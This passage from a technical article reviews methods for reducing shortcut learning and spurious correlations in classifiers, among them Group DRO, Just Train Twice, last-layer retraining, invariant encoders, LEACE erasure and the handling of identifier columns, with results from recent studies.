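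The method has worked well with hundreds of minority examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested harder cases, which they consider more typical of medicine. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with as few as eight images of a minority group in training and two in validation. With two validation images, one mistake changes the group's accuracy by 50 percentage points, which makes it very hard to choose good settings. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than Group DRO. However, Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

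The most consistent method in their tests was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It edits each picture until the network changes its answer, and then a person or a reliable model checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. This creates exceptions to the shortcut, so the method can work even if the original training data contain none. Bender also helped develop the method, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

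### Does the network learn the shortcut first?

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, tries to find the minority examples without group labels. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, and so makes most of its early mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails.

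Recent theory supports this assumption under certain conditions. In the XOR theorem, the network learns the shortcut first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that one can stop training too early. Until the network has learned the shortcut, its mistakes may have little to do with the minority group. One can also stop too late, since a network that eventually classifies both groups correctly leaves no mistakes to collect.

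*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a different simplified model. The network initially learns the spurious feature faster if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, it has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the animal's shape. At 75%, it has to be twice as strong. Just Train Twice is therefore least reliable for moderate correlations.

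In practice, Just Train Twice still depends partly on group labels, which help in choosing when to stop the first network and how much extra weight to give its mistakes. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested the method on four datasets. When the researchers chose these settings by overall validation accuracy, it beat ordinary training only on a simple dataset of handwritten digits. With group labels in the validation set, it mostly matched the other methods, though the result depended heavily on how the researchers defined the groups.

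A fully trained network's response to altered pictures may be a better way to find the minority examples than its early mistakes. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used this method on Waterbirds, a standard test in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Giving more weight to the suspected minority examples raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered it on the majority groups by one or two points. The method flagged about twice as many examples as the real minority groups contained, so the selection need not be very precise. But this was a single run on one dataset.

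Giving extra weight to difficult examples also creates a security risk, because examples corrupted by an attacker can look just like those from a minority group. In one case in *Like Oil and Water* (2025), methods that amplify such examples raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

### Is the core feature already in the encoder?

Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the encoder fixed and retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that the encoder has learned the core feature but the original last layer gives it too little weight. The method takes little compute and needs group labels only for the retraining set and for choosing hyperparameters.

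The XOR simulations partly support this assumption. When some neurons learned the signal and others learned the shortcut, a new last layer could give more weight to the neurons that learned the signal. In the theorem's setting, however, there is hardly any signal for the new layer to use.

Earlier work had found that retraining a network's last layer could help even if the new data had the same imbalance as the old. To find out why, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the retraining data, using two image datasets and two text datasets. Retraining tended to help only if the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. Several methods that seem to work without group labels turned out to improve the balance indirectly,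 for example by giving more weight to examples that were difficult for the first network.

The same experiment is good evidence that these encoders contained the core feature, because a network with a retrained last layer did about as well on its worst group as a whole network trained with the same balance. But all the encoders had been pretrained on large general collections of pictures or text, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw the biased data. An encoder trained from scratch on a biased dataset might not do as well. On one of the text datasets, accuracy on the worst group fell as the groups approached equal size, so exact balance isn't always best.

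An encoder can also contain the core feature in a form that the last layer can't separate from the shortcut. If one output is $c + s$ and another is $s$, the last layer can subtract them to get $c$. If $c + s$ is the only output that contains either feature, any weight on it uses both. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that this mixing limits Deep Feature Reweighting in image networks. Its method also retrains the earlier step that combines information from different parts of the picture, because the animal and the background are still separate at that point.

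Group DRO, Just Train Twice and Deep Feature Reweighting all need examples that break the correlation between the shortcut and the label, and there may be none for an identifier. All packets from one flow have the same label, so no weighting of the examples can produce a packet with that flow's sequence numbers and a different label. Randomising the field creates such examples, so it is a better remedy for identifiers.

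### Training an encoder to be invariant

An encoder is invariant to a nuisance, such as the camera angle, if changing the nuisance doesn't change the encoder's output. In *RED PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) trained invariant encoders for anomaly detection. They had pictures of normal objects, each labelled with its nuisance value, and wanted the detector to flag unusual objects but not familiar objects in unusual positions.

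Their training pushes the vectors for different pictures apart, but only if the pictures have the same nuisance value, such as the same camera angle. Otherwise, the encoder could keep two pictures apart by recording their angles. Pushing pictures apart within each angle tends to spread that angle's vectors evenly over the same sphere, so that the distribution of vectors is the same for every angle. A second network then has to reconstruct each picture from its vector and its nuisance label, so the encoder has to preserve everything except the nuisance.

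On SmallNORB, a set of toy photographs, this mostly worked. The detector should treat familiar objects at new angles the same as ordinary ones, so the AUC for telling them apart should be 0.5. It was 0.58, compared with 0.87 for the best competing detector, and overall accuracy was about the same. On pictures of shoes, the nuisance was whether the picture was a photograph or a sketch. The method detected unusual shoes much better than its competitors, but the corresponding AUC was still 0.71, so it had not removed the nuisance.

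Cohen and colleagues note that such methods work less well on uncurated data, and that the relevant features should have similar distributions for each nuisance value. The second condition is a serious problem when the nuisance is a shortcut. In the chest X-ray data, for example, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others. An encoder that has to produce the same distribution of vectors for each hospital also has to remove some of the information about pneumonia.

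### Erasing an attribute from finished embeddings

If an encoder is too expensive to retrain, a developer can try to remove an attribute from its output. LEACE, a widely used method, applies a linear transformation that changes the vectors as little as possible while making their average the same for examples with and without the attribute. On the data used to fit the transformation, no linear probe can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

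A nonlinear probe may still succeed where a linear one fails. Suppose a vector contains one number, which is 0 for people without glasses and either −1 or 1, equally often, for people with glasses. The average is 0 for both groups, so a linear probe learns nothing, but a probe that uses the number's absolute value can identify the glasses every time.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much this matters in real encoders. They chose 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, with one attribute as the task and the other as the one to erase, and used four image encoders. They trained new probes on the erased vectors and tested them on photographs of other people. The average AUCs were:

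| Probe for the erased attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit the erasure | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The 0.5 follows from how LEACE works, so it is not evidence that the attribute is gone. A decoder with even one hidden layer could still use most of the information the encoder captured about it.

Linear erasure can also damage the task. He and colleagues show this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the pictures with a tube and 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score depends only on the diagnosis and is $d$ points higher, on average, for a collapsed lung. The average scores of pictures with and without a tube then differ by

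$$0.88d - 0.11d = 0.77d.$$

Erasure requires this difference to be zero, so $d$ has to be zero too. The only way to keep a useful linear score is to lower it for patients with a tube, which makes the score depend on the tube again, in the opposite direction.

With an encoder trained on chest X-rays, LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier's diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. It also worsened diagnosis for the patients a shortcut would miss, those with a collapsed lung but no tube. The AUC for distinguishing them from people with neither fell from 0.886 to 0.808. A small neural network, which could still find the information, lost only two points overall.

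The version by He and colleagues removes only the differences between pictures with the same diagnosis. It brought the linear AUC back to 0.865, and the tube was about as easy to detect within each diagnosis as after LEACE. However, it needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis, and it also leaves nonlinear information in place.

### Sparsity, gates and separate parameters

A sparsity penalty, such as L1, works well for removing uninformative features, because the model loses almost no accuracy without them. Spurious features are harder to remove this way because they help predict the label in the training data. If one spurious column predicts the label as well as three core features combined, the penalty makes the model even more likely to rely on that column.

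There is little direct evidence about how sparsity penalties affect shortcuts. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, applied an L1 penalty to a model that predicts income from census data. The model dropped education and working hours and relied on whether the person was a husband. This result comes from one penalty strength on one dataset, so it only illustrates the risk. The paper's alternative is to delete any column with an unusually large weight in a linear model, but core features can have large weights too.

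A gate multiplies an input by a number between 0 and 1. If this number is fixed after training, a gate in a shared encoder has the same problem as any other shared weight. A gate computed from each dataset's labelled examples avoids this problem. For example, it could open only for columns whose correlation with the label exceeds 0.3 in those examples. With 100 examples, about 0.3% of pure noise columns would pass, while a column with a true correlation of 0.5 almost always would. Attention to labelled examples, as in TabPFN, can act as a more flexible gate. However, a spurious column would also pass, because it does correlate with the label in those examples.

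Separate parameters for each column or dataset remove the conflict, but each set of parameters needs enough labelled data. A common compromise is to start from shared weights and let each dataset's weights move away from them as its labelled data grows. In the earlier case, the right weight is 1 in half of the datasets and 0 in the rest, and the labels have a noise variance of 1. With ten examples from a new dataset, the shared weight adds 0.25 to the squared error, a separately estimated weight adds about 0.10, and the best combination of the two adds about 0.07.

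### Which remedies work in a shared encoder?

A shared encoder with fixed weights can treat an input differently in a new dataset only if it receives information about the input's role there. The remedies differ in where that information comes from.

| Remedy | What a new dataset has to supply | Can the shared weights stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, masking, relative values | Knowledge of which columns are identifiers | Yes |
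| Randomising, ID dropout | The same knowledge | Yes, if the encoder trained this way |
| Group DRO, Just Train Twice | Labelled data that include exceptions | No |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with labels | Yes, if the encoder keeps the core feature |
| Invariant training | The same nuisance as in training | Yes, but only for that nuisance |
| Linear erasure | Examples labelled with the nuisance | Yes, but a nonlinear decoder can undo it |
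| Sparsity penalty or fixed gate | Nothing | Yes, but it can't adapt to a new role |
| Gate based on labels | Labelled examples | Yes, for uninformative inputs |
| Parameters for each dataset | Enough labelled examples to fit them | Yes, apart from the new parameters |

Changing the input is the safest way to handle identifiers because it doesn't depend on what the encoder has learned. Software can often recognise an identifier from its name or its number of distinct values, even in an unfamiliar database. For ordinary columns whose role varies, labels are needed to determine which ones to ignore. This selection can happen in the encoder, if it receives labels, or in the decoder. The column-wise encoders keep each column separate so that the decoder can still select among them.

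Spurious features are harder for a model to learn to ignore. If the labelled examples from the new dataset contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, no method can tell from those examples alone that it is misleading. That requires examples that break the correlation, a second source of data, or knowledge of how the data arose.

### When an identifier carries real information

Removing an identifier can make a model worse. A shop may know that one customer returns most of what she orders, but a model without the customer number can't link her past returns to her new orders. In the iPinYou advertising data, the IP address encouraged memorisation, but removing it lowered the AUC after one pass through the training data.

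The useful part is usually the customer's history, and the shop can supply that without the number. Suppose customers return 20% of orders on average, and that individual return rates vary with a variance of 0.032. The best estimate for a customer who has returned $k$ of $n$ earlier orders is then

$$\frac{k + 0.8}{n + 4},$$

if return rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions. Someone who has returned three of five orders gets 42%, and a new customer gets 20%. For customers with five earlier orders, this estimate lowers the squared error by 11% on average compared with predicting 20% for everyone. It also means the same thing for every customer, so a model can learn how to use it from old customers and apply it to new ones. The shop has to calculate it only from orders whose outcome it knew at the time of the prediction, or the column will leak the answer.

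A trained embedding of the customer number may reflect tastes that the summary of a customer's history leaves out. In that case, the shop can keep the number and use ID dropout so that the model also works for new customers.

A reasonable rule for deciding whether to keep an input is:

1. Delete the input if it won't be available when the model makes its prediction, or if its link with the label comes only from how someone collected the data.
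2. If it identifies people or devices that won't come back, delete or randomise it.
3. If some of them will come back, replace the identifier with their history, or keep it with ID dropout. Compare these options on later data, with separate scores for new and returning entities.
4. Keep the version that helps with returning entities only if it does no harm to new ones. Otherwise, use separate models for the two.

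The first step has to come before any comparison of scores, because a model tested on archived X-rays would score higher if it used a cue such as the chest tube, which appears only after treatment.
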